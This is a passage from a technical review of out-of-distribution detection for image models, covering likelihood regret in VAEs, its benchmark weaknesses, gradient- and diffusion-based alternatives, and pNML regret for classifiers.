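Li and colleagues argue that a new score should always do at least as well as plain likelihood, a property they call incremental effectiveness. Let $S(x)$ be a score that is high for familiar inputs. They first measure the gap between its average on familiar and foreign data, and then compare that gap with likelihood's:

$$\mathcal{G}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p}[S(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_O}[S(x)], \qquad \mathcal{A}(S) = \mathcal{G}(S) - \mathcal{G}(\log p_\theta).$$

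A score is incrementally effective on a pair of datasets if $\mathcal{A}(S) \ge 0$. For likelihood regret, $S(x) = -\mathrm{LR}(x)$. If the trained encoder's ELBO stands in for the log-likelihood, it cancels, and only the re-fitted ELBO remains:

$$\mathcal{A}(-\mathrm{LR}) = \mathbb{E}_{p_O}\left[\mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\hat\tau(x))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\hat\tau(x))\right].$$

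This is positive when foreign images have the higher re-fitted ELBO, as they usually do on the hard pairs, and negative when the re-fitted ELBO already ranks the datasets correctly. Regret is therefore not guaranteed to match likelihood where likelihood works, which is consistent with its lower AUROCs for models trained on SVHN.

The formal test is a poor measure of detection, though, because it depends on the scale of the score. Suppose familiar images have an average ELBO of −5,000 nats and an average regret of 20, while foreign images average −8,000 and 60. The gap is 3,000 nats for likelihood and 40 for regret, so $\mathcal{A}$ is −2,960, even though regret could still separate the two groups perfectly. Multiplying regret by 100 would raise $\mathcal{A}$ to 1,000 without changing how regret ranks the images, and AUROC depends only on that ranking.

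A useless detector can also pass the test. On CIFAR-100/SVHN, regret improves on likelihood by 0.27 but is still worse than guessing. The AUROCs in the table are better evidence than the sign of $\mathcal{A}$, and they support the narrower criticism that regret sometimes loses information contained in the likelihood.

Resultant starts from the ELBO and changes it in two ways. It replaces the Gaussian prior in the KL penalty with a distribution fitted to the codes of the training images, which covers fewer foreign codes. It then adds a complexity term, multiplied by a scale factor computed from the training data. To measure complexity, the method counts the components $n(x)$ that a matrix decomposition needs to reproduce the image to a set accuracy, and compares this with a reference count $n_{\mathrm{ID}}$ for the training set:

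$$C(x) = \begin{cases} n(x)/n_{\mathrm{ID}} & \text{if } n(x) < n_{\mathrm{ID}}, \\ 2 - n(x)/n_{\mathrm{ID}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The term is largest for images of typical complexity and falls for both simpler and more complex ones. Resultant penalises complex out-of-distribution images, which the ordinary input complexity score favours. Resultant took 14.6 milliseconds to score a colour image on an Nvidia A100, compared with 9.6 for plain likelihood, and fitting the prior added about half an hour to the five to seven hours of training.

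Resultant matches or beats likelihood on all ten pairs, but its guarantee also holds only under certain conditions. For example, if the training images have complexities of 10 and 30 and $n_{\mathrm{ID}}$ is 20, each gets $C(x) = 0.5$. Out-of-distribution images with a complexity of 20 get $C(x) = 1$, so the correction favours them over the training images.

### A test on nine datasets

Chauhan and colleagues tested more pairs, 41 in total. They trained VAEs on four greyscale and five colour datasets, and tested each dataset against the others of its type and against noise. The datasets included the usual collections as well as photographs of hand signs, German traffic signs and cars seen by surveillance cameras. They computed regret with Xiao and colleagues' published code, re-fitted the encoder for 100 rounds per image, and averaged the results over three separately trained VAEs.

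On the greyscale datasets, the bias-corrected likelihood and the competing scores had comparable average AUROCs. On the colour datasets, the corrected likelihood did as well as the others or better. It had the highest average for the CelebA model, although regret and input complexity did better there on some out-of-distribution datasets, such as SVHN. The comparison is not entirely even, because the competing scores used VAEs with 100-dimensional codes to match the original regret paper, while the corrected likelihood used 20 dimensions and contrast-stretched images.

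The 50- to 100-fold speed-up over regret, measured on 500 images from each test set, is a clearer advantage. At the 0.3 seconds per image that Xiao and colleagues report, computing regret for a million images would take about three and a half days on one machine.

These tests also confirm two weaknesses of input complexity that the rerun by Li and colleagues did not show. The score did poorly on SVHN/CIFAR-10, and it deteriorated on noise for models trained on SVHN, CelebA and CIFAR-10. Chauhan and colleagues drew their noise independently for every pixel and colour channel, so the noise images with suspiciously high likelihoods in the original paper cannot fully explain the poor results on noise. They used a VAE nearly identical to that of Xiao and colleagues, which again suggests that the ranking of the scores depends on the model.

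Almost every score did poorly for VAEs trained on CIFAR-10. The corrected likelihood had AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.66 on every out-of-distribution dataset except noise. To find out why, Chauhan and colleagues trained a separate VAE on each of four CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, ships, frogs and deer). The average AUROC of the corrected likelihood rose by between 0.06 and 0.20, so the variety of the full dataset seems to cause part of the problem.

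Chauhan and colleagues attribute the rest to position. A VAE has to reproduce each pixel in its place, so it learns where things usually appear in the frame. Shifting traffic signs by up to 10 pixels, turning faces upside down or rotating cars by 90 degrees lowered the likelihood of images from the model's own test set. CIFAR-10 has no consistent layout for a VAE to learn. They suggest that methods which optimise the latent code, such as regret, may therefore do better than likelihood on varied data. The later CIFAR-100 result gives this limited support, since regret did better than likelihood there but was still not useful.

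### Reading more from the same small VAE

Huang and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10/SVHN with the small VAE from Xiao and colleagues' code, without re-fitting anything to the test image. Their method, LPath, computes three numbers for each image: the reconstruction error, the length of the vector of latent means, and the length of the vector of latent standard deviations. The outlier detector COPOD then learns how these numbers are distributed on the training set and flags unusual combinations.

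The regret AUROCs in Huang and colleagues' comparison match the original $\mathrm{LR}_E$ figures after rounding, and the entries for datasets missing from the original tables are blank. They almost certainly copied the numbers, so their table adds no evidence about regret itself. LPath's 0.11 advantage on CIFAR-10/SVHN also reflects a change in training, because they modified the VAE's objective to keep the code means of familiar images close to a sphere.

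| Trained on | Tested on | ELBO | LPath |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | Its own images, mirrored | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | Its own images, upside down | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SVHN | Its own images, upside down | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Its own images, upside down | 0.83 | 0.81 |

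The ELBO column also shows how much baselines vary. On Fashion-MNIST/MNIST it is 0.87, compared with 0.201 in the original paper and 0.235 in the tests by Li and colleagues. At 0.87, the most famous greyscale failure almost disappears before any correction.

Another version of LPath combines two VAEs, one with a code of one or two dimensions and one with about 1,000. The first reconstructs out-of-distribution images badly because its code is so small, and the second provides the code statistics. This version scored 0.98 on CIFAR-10/SVHN and 0.96 on SVHN/CIFAR-10, so it also does slightly worse than the ELBO on the second pair, where the ELBO was already nearly perfect.

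### Baselines that pass from paper to paper

Several 2026 papers on detection without labels compare their methods with other scores instead of regret. The main comparison in *The Signal in the Noise* uses likelihood, typicality and DoSE, which fits a second model to several statistics of the first. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* cites regret, but its experiments on tabular data and MNIST use likelihood, uncertainty, typicality and kernel methods as baselines.

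*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reproduces its table of baseline results from an earlier paper. One row, labelled "LR", gives an AUROC of 0.064 on CIFAR-10/SVHN. "LR" here refers to the background ratio of Ren and colleagues, but a reader could easily mistake it for likelihood regret.

Copied figures don't show how much a score can change between implementations. The same table gives the ensemble score WAIC an AUROC of 0.143 on CIFAR-10/SVHN, but Choi and colleagues had reported perfect separation with five Glows, and Li and colleagues measured 0.943 with five VAEs. A method's rank in such a table may therefore depend on which implementation of the baseline the figures come from.

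The problem also affects classifiers. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports that Energy, a common score computed from a classifier's outputs, has AUROCs from 0.525 to 0.904 on ImageNet depending on which of 11 networks supplies the outputs. Without out-of-distribution examples, a user cannot tell in advance how well the score will work with a given network. The CIFAR-100 failure shows a similar dependence for regret, but on the training set.

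### The mismatch inside SVHN

SVHN appears in most of these comparisons, sometimes as the in-distribution dataset and sometimes as the out-of-distribution one. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* found that SVHN's official training and test images do not come from the same distribution. The paper compared random sets of 10,000 images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two image sets are in the features of a pretrained classifier.

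| Comparison | SVHN | SVHN after remixing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images with other training images | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Training images with test images | 16.7 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

The SVHN test images seem to be easier examples of the same kind of picture as the training images. A diffusion model and a VAE both gave the test images higher likelihood, although the models were trained to maximise likelihood on the training images. A classifier's loss barely changes when the two sets are mixed and split again, which may be why the mismatch went unnoticed for so long. The paper proposes a remixed split, SVHN-Remix, for work on generative models.

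The mismatch probably overstates how well likelihood does on SVHN/CIFAR-10, because likelihood separates unusually easy house numbers more widely from the photographs. Regret does worse than likelihood on this pair, among others, so the benchmark may exaggerate the difference. On CIFAR-10/SVHN, the easy test images probably worsen likelihood's tendency to score house numbers above photographs.

The encoder's shortfall tends to grow with the difficulty of the images, so SVHN's easier test images probably also have lower regret than its training images. This would help regret when SVHN is the in-distribution dataset and hurt it when SVHN is out-of-distribution. The effect is likely small next to the difference between house numbers and photographs, but it could matter when scores differ by only a few hundredths. SVHN-Remix offers a simple way to measure it.

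### Famous pairs and kinds of shift

Chauhan and colleagues warn against judging a score by a few difficult pairs such as CIFAR-10/SVHN. A correction can succeed there by lowering the likelihood of simple images too much, but fail when the datasets are swapped. In their tests, the background ratio did very well on SVHN/CelebA but failed on CelebA/SVHN. Researchers who check a score on CIFAR-10/SVHN while developing it are, in effect, tuning it on out-of-distribution data.

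The famous benchmark pairs also mix two kinds of difference. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the images look different. (This Li is not the Li who proposed Resultant.) SVHN house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in both ways, so a detector could score 0.99 using only the smoothness of SVHN images, not their content.

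How well likelihood detects a shift depends heavily on the kind of shift. When Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise of scale 0.1 to CIFAR-10 test images, a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 detected them by likelihood alone with an AUROC of 0.943. The same kind of model scored 0.529, close to chance, on clean CIFAR-100 photographs, which show different objects. Likelihood thus responds to noise that leaves the objects recognisable but barely registers a change of object.

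Turning an image upside down rearranges its pixels without changing their values. Likelihood's AUROC for detecting flipped images was 0.742 for a model trained on CelebA, but 0.495 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.504 for one trained on SVHN. Resultant raised these to 0.857, 0.537 and 0.527. A VAE can learn that faces are usually upright, whereas many digits and photographed objects look nearly as plausible upside down.

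Likelihood regret's AUROC of 0.582 on CIFAR-10/CIFAR-100 is typical of methods that use neither labels nor pretrained features. In the table reproduced in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, six scores fall between 0.520 and 0.615 on this pair. An energy-based model, which learns to score each image without normalising the score into a probability, reaches 0.830.

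The features matter more than the choice of score. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the internal features of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and its likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.869. Likelihood can therefore be useful for detecting semantic shift when the inputs already emphasise content. The comparison with likelihood regret is unequal, because the classifier learned those features from class labels, which regret does not use.

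### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues make a more basic criticism, which mostly concerns classifiers. Training a classifier doesn't require it to learn features beyond those that separate its own classes. They trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by measuring how far the dogs' features were from those of the training classes. The AUROC was 0.537, because the classifier's training had never required it to tell cats from dogs.

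This part of the criticism applies less directly to a VAE, which has to keep enough information to reproduce the whole image. But the criticism also covers density models, because a model of $p(x)$ supplies only the denominator of the ratio $p_O(x)/p(x)$ that an optimal detector needs. In the example given, familiar data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and foreign data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags points far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model with the same variance and a mean far to the left fits the familiar data very poorly, but it flags points on the right, where the foreign data are, and reaches about 0.92.

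They found the same tension in real models. When they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features of an ImageNet classifier and then deliberately worsened the fit, detection improved steadily. Among normalizing flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, those with better likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10.

Le Lan and Dinh, among others, object that $p(x)$ depends on the coordinates of the input. This objection doesn't apply to the regret of a trained VAE with a continuous decoder, because a change of coordinates adds the same term to both ELBOs and the term cancels. A new VAE trained on the transformed images could still learn a different encoder.

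The larger objection is that the quality of the encoder's code is only indirect evidence about where an image came from. On CIFAR-100/SVHN, the encoder may have produced poor codes for the in-distribution images and good codes for the out-of-distribution ones. More optimisation would not fix this, because it only measures the encoder's error more precisely.

Li, Lu and colleagues also question whether a detector should always flag out-of-distribution images. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its doctors usually want the system to keep working on the new images, and a detector that rejects them all is a nuisance. Benchmarks that label images by dataset count every such change as out-of-distribution, so a high AUROC on them does not mean the detector flags the changes a user would want to know about.

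### Beyond the standard image sets

There is less evidence from data other than everyday photographs and digits. It includes the original DNA test and the tests by Chauhan and colleagues on hand signs, traffic signs and surveillance images of cars. These images are closer to real uses than CIFAR-10, but the out-of-distribution images still come from other datasets, not from the unusual cases that a traffic system would encounter.

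Chauhan and colleagues expect VAEs to suit medical images such as retinal scans and MRI, because the anatomy appears in nearly the same place each time, but they leave the test to future work. This consistency also carries a risk, because shifting traffic signs by a few pixels made them look out-of-distribution. A healthy patient's scan might look out-of-distribution too if the patient lay slightly off-centre. Regret would probably share this sensitivity if the encoder had been trained only on centred scans. A useful medical test would therefore include both scans showing disease and healthy scans with ordinary variations in position and equipment, and would count alarms on the healthy scans as errors.

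## Regret in flows, diffusion models and classifiers

Regret extends to any generative model that has a part worth re-fitting to a single input. Let $\theta^*$ be the trained parameters and $A$ a set of parameter settings that includes them. The regret of $x$ over $A$ is

$$R_A(x) = \max_{\theta\in A}\log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta^*}(x).$$

Whether the score works depends on $A$. If re-fitting brings every input to the same maximum, the first term is constant and regret ranks inputs by how low their likelihood is, as happened when Xiao and colleagues re-fitted the VAE's decoder. If $A$ allows hardly any change, regret is close to zero for every input. In a VAE, where the ELBO replaces $\log p_\theta(x)$, re-fitting only the code distribution avoids both problems because the fixed decoder limits the gain.

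The Gaussian example used earlier to explain the reversal shows how much depends on this choice. The model is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and foreign inputs have a variance of 0.25 in each dimension. If re-fitting can change only the mean, the best mean for any input is the input itself, so every input has the same density after re-fitting and the regret is $\tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$. The regret averages 1,536 nats for familiar inputs and 384 for foreign ones, so it wrongly ranks familiar inputs as more foreign.

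Now suppose re-fitting may change only one standard deviation, shared by all dimensions. With $r = \|x\|^2/3072$, the best variance is $r$ and the regret is

$$\tfrac{3072}{2}\,(r - 1 - \log r).$$

The score is about 0.5 nats for a typical familiar input and about 977 for a foreign one, so it separates them almost perfectly. It would miss foreign inputs of ordinary length, such as samples from the model with every negative value made positive.

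### Re-fitting the last layer

Because a normalizing flow is invertible, changing the code would mean scoring a different image. An autoregressive model has no code. In both, re-fitting has to change weights that determine the likelihood. Regret is then a true likelihood ratio, and $\log p_\theta(x)$ no longer cancels exactly. Much of it may still cancel if most layers stay fixed, because an image with high likelihood under the trained model will probably also have high likelihood under the re-fitted one.

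In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Xiao and colleagues tried likelihood regret on PixelCNN and Glow. To avoid overfitting, they re-fitted only PixelCNN's last convolutional layer and Glow's last coupling block, a group of layers that transforms some of the values by amounts computed from the rest.

| Trained on | Tested on | Glow | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.995 | 0.987 |
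| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 0.989 | 0.964 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Constant | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.894 | 0.889 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.735 | 0.774 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.643 | 0.686 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 1 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant | 0.989 | 1 |

These AUROCs are all within 0.06 of those for the VAE, and none shows a reversal. They are the best evidence that regret does not need an encoder, but that evidence is limited. Xiao and colleagues did not report the number of steps or the learning rate, and they did not compare the last layer with any other choice. The 0.894 for Glow on CIFAR-10/SVHN is also below the 0.950 that Serrà and colleagues reported for input complexity on a full-sized Glow.

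Reviewer 2 objected that other options, such as optimising the latent code directly, had not been tested, and warned that too few experiments could misguide other researchers. That option is not available in a flow, but the broader objection still applies. According to the meta-review of Xiao and colleagues' paper, one reviewer found the evaluations insufficient or hastily executed. The published paper omits the Glow and PixelCNN results and says only that regret should extend to other models "if a good optimizable model configuration is defined".

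### What one optimisation step gains

A detector can approximate regret without re-fitting the model. Let $g$ be the gradient of $\log p_\theta(x)$ with respect to the parameters, taken at $\theta^*$. A small gradient step of size $\gamma$ changes the parameters by $\gamma g$ and raises the log-likelihood by about $\gamma\|g\|^2$. Adam, the optimiser used to compute regret in a VAE, first moves every parameter by about $\gamma$ regardless of the size of its gradient, so its first step gains about $\gamma\sum_j|g_j|$. With two parameters, gradients of 3 and 4, and $\gamma = 0.01$, the gradient step gains about 0.25 nats and Adam's first step gains about 0.07.

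In both cases, a steeper gradient means a larger gain, so the size of the gradient approximates the regret of a short search. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network instead of 100 or more.

A full search also depends on how quickly the slope flattens. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $-\log p_\theta(x)$. If the log-likelihood is close to quadratic around $\theta^*$, the best step is $H^{-1}g$ and it gains

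$$R_A(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,g^\top H^{-1} g.$$

Statisticians have used both sides of this approximation for decades. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, treat detection as a test of whether the trained parameters are right for the new input. The likelihood ratio statistic for this test is exactly twice the regret. Rao's score statistic is

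$$S_S = g^\top I^{-1} g,$$

where the Fisher information $I$ is the average of $gg^\top$ over inputs drawn from the model. It replaces $H$ with its average under the model and needs no re-fitting. In the Gaussian example with a re-fitted mean, the two statistics are equal.

Bergamin and colleagues also tried the direct approach for general models, taking a few optimisation steps from the trained parameters. The updates were so unstable that the team abandoned the two other classical statistics that needed them. Extending regret may run into the same problem, since Xiao and colleagues avoided such instability only by re-fitting one small part of the model.

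### Gradient-based detectors

The Fisher information of a large network has too many entries to store or invert. Bergamin and colleagues replaced it with a diagonal matrix estimated from the training data, or with the identity matrix, which reduces the score statistic to the squared length of the gradient. They tested two PixelCNN++ models, two Glows and a hierarchical VAE on each training set. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

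| Score | Fashion-MNIST/MNIST | CIFAR-10/SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.08–0.26 | 0.06–0.16 |
| Gradient norm | 0.77–0.95 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Score statistic | 0.87–0.96 | 0.64–0.79 |
| Typicality | 0.48–0.83 | 0.65–0.87 |
| Score statistic and typicality combined | 0.86–0.95 | 0.68–0.87 |

The gradient contains information that the likelihood lacks, but no gradient score matches regret's results on both pairs. Bergamin and colleagues suspect that the diagonal approximation is too crude for the larger models they trained on photographs. On CIFAR-10/CIFAR-100, every score was between 0.51 and 0.60. The gradient norm also failed badly on SVHN/CIFAR-10, where likelihood works well.

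The combined score uses Fisher's method. For each statistic $j$, the detector computes a p-value $p_j$, the share of held-out familiar images with a more extreme value, and then calculates $-2\sum_j \ln p_j$. If the image is familiar and the two statistics are independent, this sum follows a known distribution. For example, p-values of 0.04 and 0.10 give a sum of 11.0, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.026.

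The two statistics complement each other because they fail on different inputs. For a Gaussian model with an adjustable mean, an input at the centre has a score statistic of 0, so that statistic doesn't flag it. Typicality does, because the input's density is far higher than that of typical samples.

In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) also start from the idea that a training step on an out-of-distribution input should change a trained model a lot. They found that gradient sizes differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so one overall norm mostly reflects a few layers. Their method instead measures each layer's gradient norm, fits a distribution to these norms on in-distribution data, and flags inputs whose norms are unlikely under that distribution. It did better than the typicality test for most of the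 models and pairs of image datasets they tried.

Dauncey and colleagues also prove that the gradient of the log-density with respect to the model's parameters does not depend on the coordinates used to represent the input. A change of coordinates adds a volume term to the log-density, but that term does not involve the parameters, so it disappears from the gradient. When they converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from RGB to HSV, the densities shifted by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension. The largest shift exceeds the 1.07-bit gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the 2018 Glow experiments.

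### Diffusion models

A diffusion model resembles a VAE whose latent codes are increasingly noisy versions of the image. The noising process takes the encoder's place, but in standard models it has no learned parameters, so there is no amortization gap and no encoder to re-fit. Re-fitting the denoising network would correspond to re-fitting a VAE's decoder, which ruined the score for VAEs.

*Projection Regret* (2023) has "regret" in its title but belongs to a different family of methods. It adds noise to an image, reconstructs the image with a fast relative of the diffusion model, and measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original.

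Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, measure the path from an image to pure noise. The network's output at each step estimates the score (the gradient of the log-density with respect to the image) and sets the path's direction and speed. One statistic is the square root of the summed squared lengths of this output over all steps. Another does the same with the change in the output from step to step, which indicates how sharply the path bends. Foreign images can have higher or lower values than familiar ones, so the method fits a distribution to the training images' values and flags images whose values are unlikely under it.

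On CIFAR-10/SVHN, the score norm had an AUROC of 0.856 and the change statistic 0.965, while the likelihood of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 had 0.091. Both path statistics came from a network trained on ImageNet, not on CIFAR-10 or SVHN.

The change statistic uses lengths, which ignore signs, so it could not separate CIFAR-10 images from their negatives (0.500). A six-number version that keeps the signs scored 0.994 on the same task. With a network trained on CelebA, this version averaged 0.931 over 12 pairs using ten network evaluations per image, but it reached only 0.590 on CIFAR-10/CIFAR-100.

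Heng and colleagues also found that resizing can distort these benchmarks, because enlarging small images blurs them while shrinking large ones does not. When they enlarged CIFAR-10 images and shrank CelebA images to a common size, their ImageNet-based detector scored 0.999 on CIFAR-10/CelebA. When they first shrank the CelebA images to CIFAR-10's size and then enlarged both sets, it scored 0.502, so the earlier success came entirely from the difference in blur.

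*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the denoiser's uncertainty instead. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, and the posterior covariance describes how widely they spread around the denoiser's estimate. Its leading eigenvalues are the variances in the directions of greatest spread. EigenScore estimates up to three of them at several noise levels by perturbing the noisy image slightly and measuring how the denoiser's output changes. It then compares their sum with the sums for training images, and a high sum suggests that the image is out-of-distribution.

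EigenScore had the highest average AUROC of the nine scores compared, 0.869 over 12 dataset pairs, against 0.817 for the runner-up. Its most striking result was 0.884 on CIFAR-10/CIFAR-100, where the other scores reached at most 0.618. It scored only 0.652 with those datasets swapped, and 0.683 on CIFAR-100/SVHN, the pair on which likelihood regret failed.

The theory behind EigenScore is weaker than Shoushtari and colleagues suggest. Their result shows that a denoiser trained on familiar images makes larger errors on foreign images than one trained on those foreign images would. The detector instead compares one denoiser's uncertainty on two sets of images. Smooth images may be easy for any denoiser, so the result does not guarantee that foreign images produce larger eigenvalues. The excess error in the theory has the form of a regret, but computing it would take a second denoiser trained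 on the foreign data.

These rankings also depend on the implementation. For the six-number path score, Shoushtari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.729 on CIFAR-10/SVHN and 0.328 on SVHN/CelebA, where Heng and colleagues had reported 0.910 and 0.979.

### Goodness of fit in noise space

*The Signal in the Noise* tests the noise vector that a continuous normalizing flow computes from an image by solving a differential equation. For an in-distribution image, the vector's 3,072 values should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian, so a single image supplies enough values for a statistical test.

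The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far the distribution of the values is from a Gaussian. A second statistic tests whether the values are independent. It is the standard deviation of the strengths of the frequencies in the vector, divided by their mean, and it is about 1 for independent noise and higher when there are repeating patterns. The method converts both statistics to percentiles among held-out familiar images and takes the larger.

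In the Gaussian example, this test would immediately detect the foreign inputs, which have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. It would also detect the all-positive inputs that re-fitting the standard deviation misses.

On real images, the method had an AUROC of 0.946 on CIFAR-10/SVHN, compared with 0.105 for likelihood. It also had 0.986 on the reversed pair, SVHN/CIFAR-10, where likelihood already does well. It reached only 0.671 on CIFAR-10/CelebA. When an image has a large plain background, its noise vector keeps a visible trace of that background. This happens even with CIFAR-10 images, which causes false alarms.

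The table compares how well these scores detect out-of-distribution images when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset. The figures come from different experiments, so small differences mean little. A dash marks a pair without a reported result.

| Score | Model | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood regret | VAE | 0.875 | 0.714 | 0.582 |
| Last-layer regret | Glow | 0.894 | 0.735 | – |
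| Last-layer regret | PixelCNN | 0.889 | 0.774 | – |
| Gradient norm | Glow | 0.784 | – | 0.559 |
| Six-number path score | Diffusion, trained on CelebA | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.590 |
| EigenScore | Diffusion | 0.825 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Goodness of fit | Continuous flow | 0.946 | 0.671 | – |

### Regret in universal prediction

A separate line of work also detects out-of-distribution inputs with a quantity called regret, but it starts from classifiers. It draws on universal prediction, which studies how well a learner can predict without assumptions about how the data are generated. The learner sees training examples $x_n$ with labels $y_n$, receives a new input $x$ and assigns a probability $q(y|x)$ to each label. Its loss is $-\log q(y|x)$, where $y$ is the correct label.

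The comparator is a "genie" that knows the test label but must use a model from the learner's class and does not know which example is the test. It therefore picks the parameters $\hat\theta(x,y)$ that best fit the training set and the pair $(x,y)$ together. A learner that predicts $q$ has regret $\log p_{\hat\theta(x,y)}(y|x) - \log q(y|x)$.

The learner does not know the label, so it minimises the worst regret over all labels. The solution is the predictive normalized maximum likelihood (pNML), which takes the genie's probability for each label and divides by the sum:

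$$q(y|x) = \frac{p_{\hat\theta(x,y)}(y|x)}{\sum_{y'} p_{\hat\theta(x,y')}(y'|x)}, \qquad \Gamma = \log\sum_{y} p_{\hat\theta(x,y)}(y|x).$$

With this choice, the regret is $\Gamma$ whichever label is correct. Any other prediction gives some label a lower probability, so its regret is higher if that label is correct.

The terms of the sum come from different models, so the sum can exceed 1. If one extra example barely changes the classifier, the sum stays near 1 and $\Gamma$ is near 0. If the classifier can learn any label for $x$ equally well, every term is near 1 and $\Gamma$ approaches the logarithm of the number of classes.

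### A closed form for the last layer

Computing $\Gamma$ directly means re-fitting the classifier once for every label of every test input. Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021), in *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid this by treating the network as a fixed feature extractor and re-fitting only its last layer. Under a squared-error approximation of the training objective, they derive

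$$\Gamma = \log\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{p_i}{p_i + p_i^{\,a}\,(1-p_i)},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $p_i$ is the trained classifier's probability for class $i$. The number $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how poorly the training data cover the direction of the test input's features. Let the rows of $X$ be the training features and $x$ the test features. If the training features span the whole space, then

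$$a = \frac{u}{1+u}, \qquad u = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x.$$

Suppose the squared components of the training features along some direction add up to 100. A test vector of length 1 in that direction has $u = 0.01$ and $a \approx 0.01$. If the sum is only 0.1, the same vector has $u = 10$ and $a \approx 0.91$. In linear regression, $a$ is the hat-value, the influence of a new point on its own prediction. Dauncey and colleagues use the same quantity to motivate gradient norms.

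For a two-class case, suppose a classifier gives an image a probability of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog.

| $a$ | Genie's probability of cat, if the label is cat | Genie's probability of dog, if the label is dog | Sum | $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.905 | 0.260 | 1.165 | 0.152 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.526 | 1.435 | 0.361 |

When $a$ is 1, a single example labelled "dog" would raise the probability of dog from 0.1 to 0.53, so the classifier's confidence in "cat" is weakly supported. An ambiguous image with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has a regret of 0 when $a$ is 0, because uncertainty between known classes does not make an image out-of-distribution.

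Regret can be low for an out-of-distribution input if the classifier is confident, because when $p_i$ is almost 1 for one class, $\Gamma$ tends to 0 for any fixed $a$ below 1. Bibas and colleagues show this on a small dataset of flower measurements, where regret is low in regions without training points if they are far from the boundary between the classes. They state that regret is 0 for confident predictions whatever the direction of the features, but when $a$ is exactly 1, their formula gives a regret that approaches $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$ with two classes.

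### Results on 74 benchmarks

Bibas and colleagues tested the score on 74 combinations of network, training set and out-of-distribution dataset. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a 30-class subset of ImageNet. They applied the regret score to networks prepared for existing detectors, scaling all feature vectors to length 1, with no further training or tuning.

The headline gain of 15.6% is in percentage points, a rise in AUROC from 0.714 to 0.870. It comes from a network trained for the Energy score, with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set and downscaled ImageNet photographs as the out-of-distribution set. The largest gain over the basic method, which uses the classifier's highest probability, was from 0.306 to 1 on Gaussian noise. On the CIFAR and SVHN networks, the gains over the strongest competing methods were at most about 0.03, partly because those methods already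 had AUROCs close to 1.

The 74 combinations do not include CIFAR-10/CIFAR-100, the pair on which likelihood regret is barely better than guessing. It is also unclear how the score compares with newer detectors. Shoushtari and colleagues compared nine scores in 2025 but included neither pNML regret nor likelihood regret.

### How the two regrets differ

The regret of pNML concerns a prediction about the image and is computed by adding up the genie's probabilities over all possible answers. Likelihood regret concerns the likelihood of the image itself, so it doesn't need the class labels that pNML requires. A low $\Gamma$ means that one more example would hardly change the classifier's answer. A photograph of an unknown kind of vehicle can therefore have a low $\Gamma$ if its features closely match those of trucks, even though "truck" is wrong.

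Replacing labels with whole images in the pNML formula would not produce a detector, because the sum would run over every possible image and $\Gamma$ would be the same for all of them. The usable quantity is the genie's advantage over the trained model on the image being tested. This is regret in the sense of $R_A$, except that the genie also has to fit the training set.

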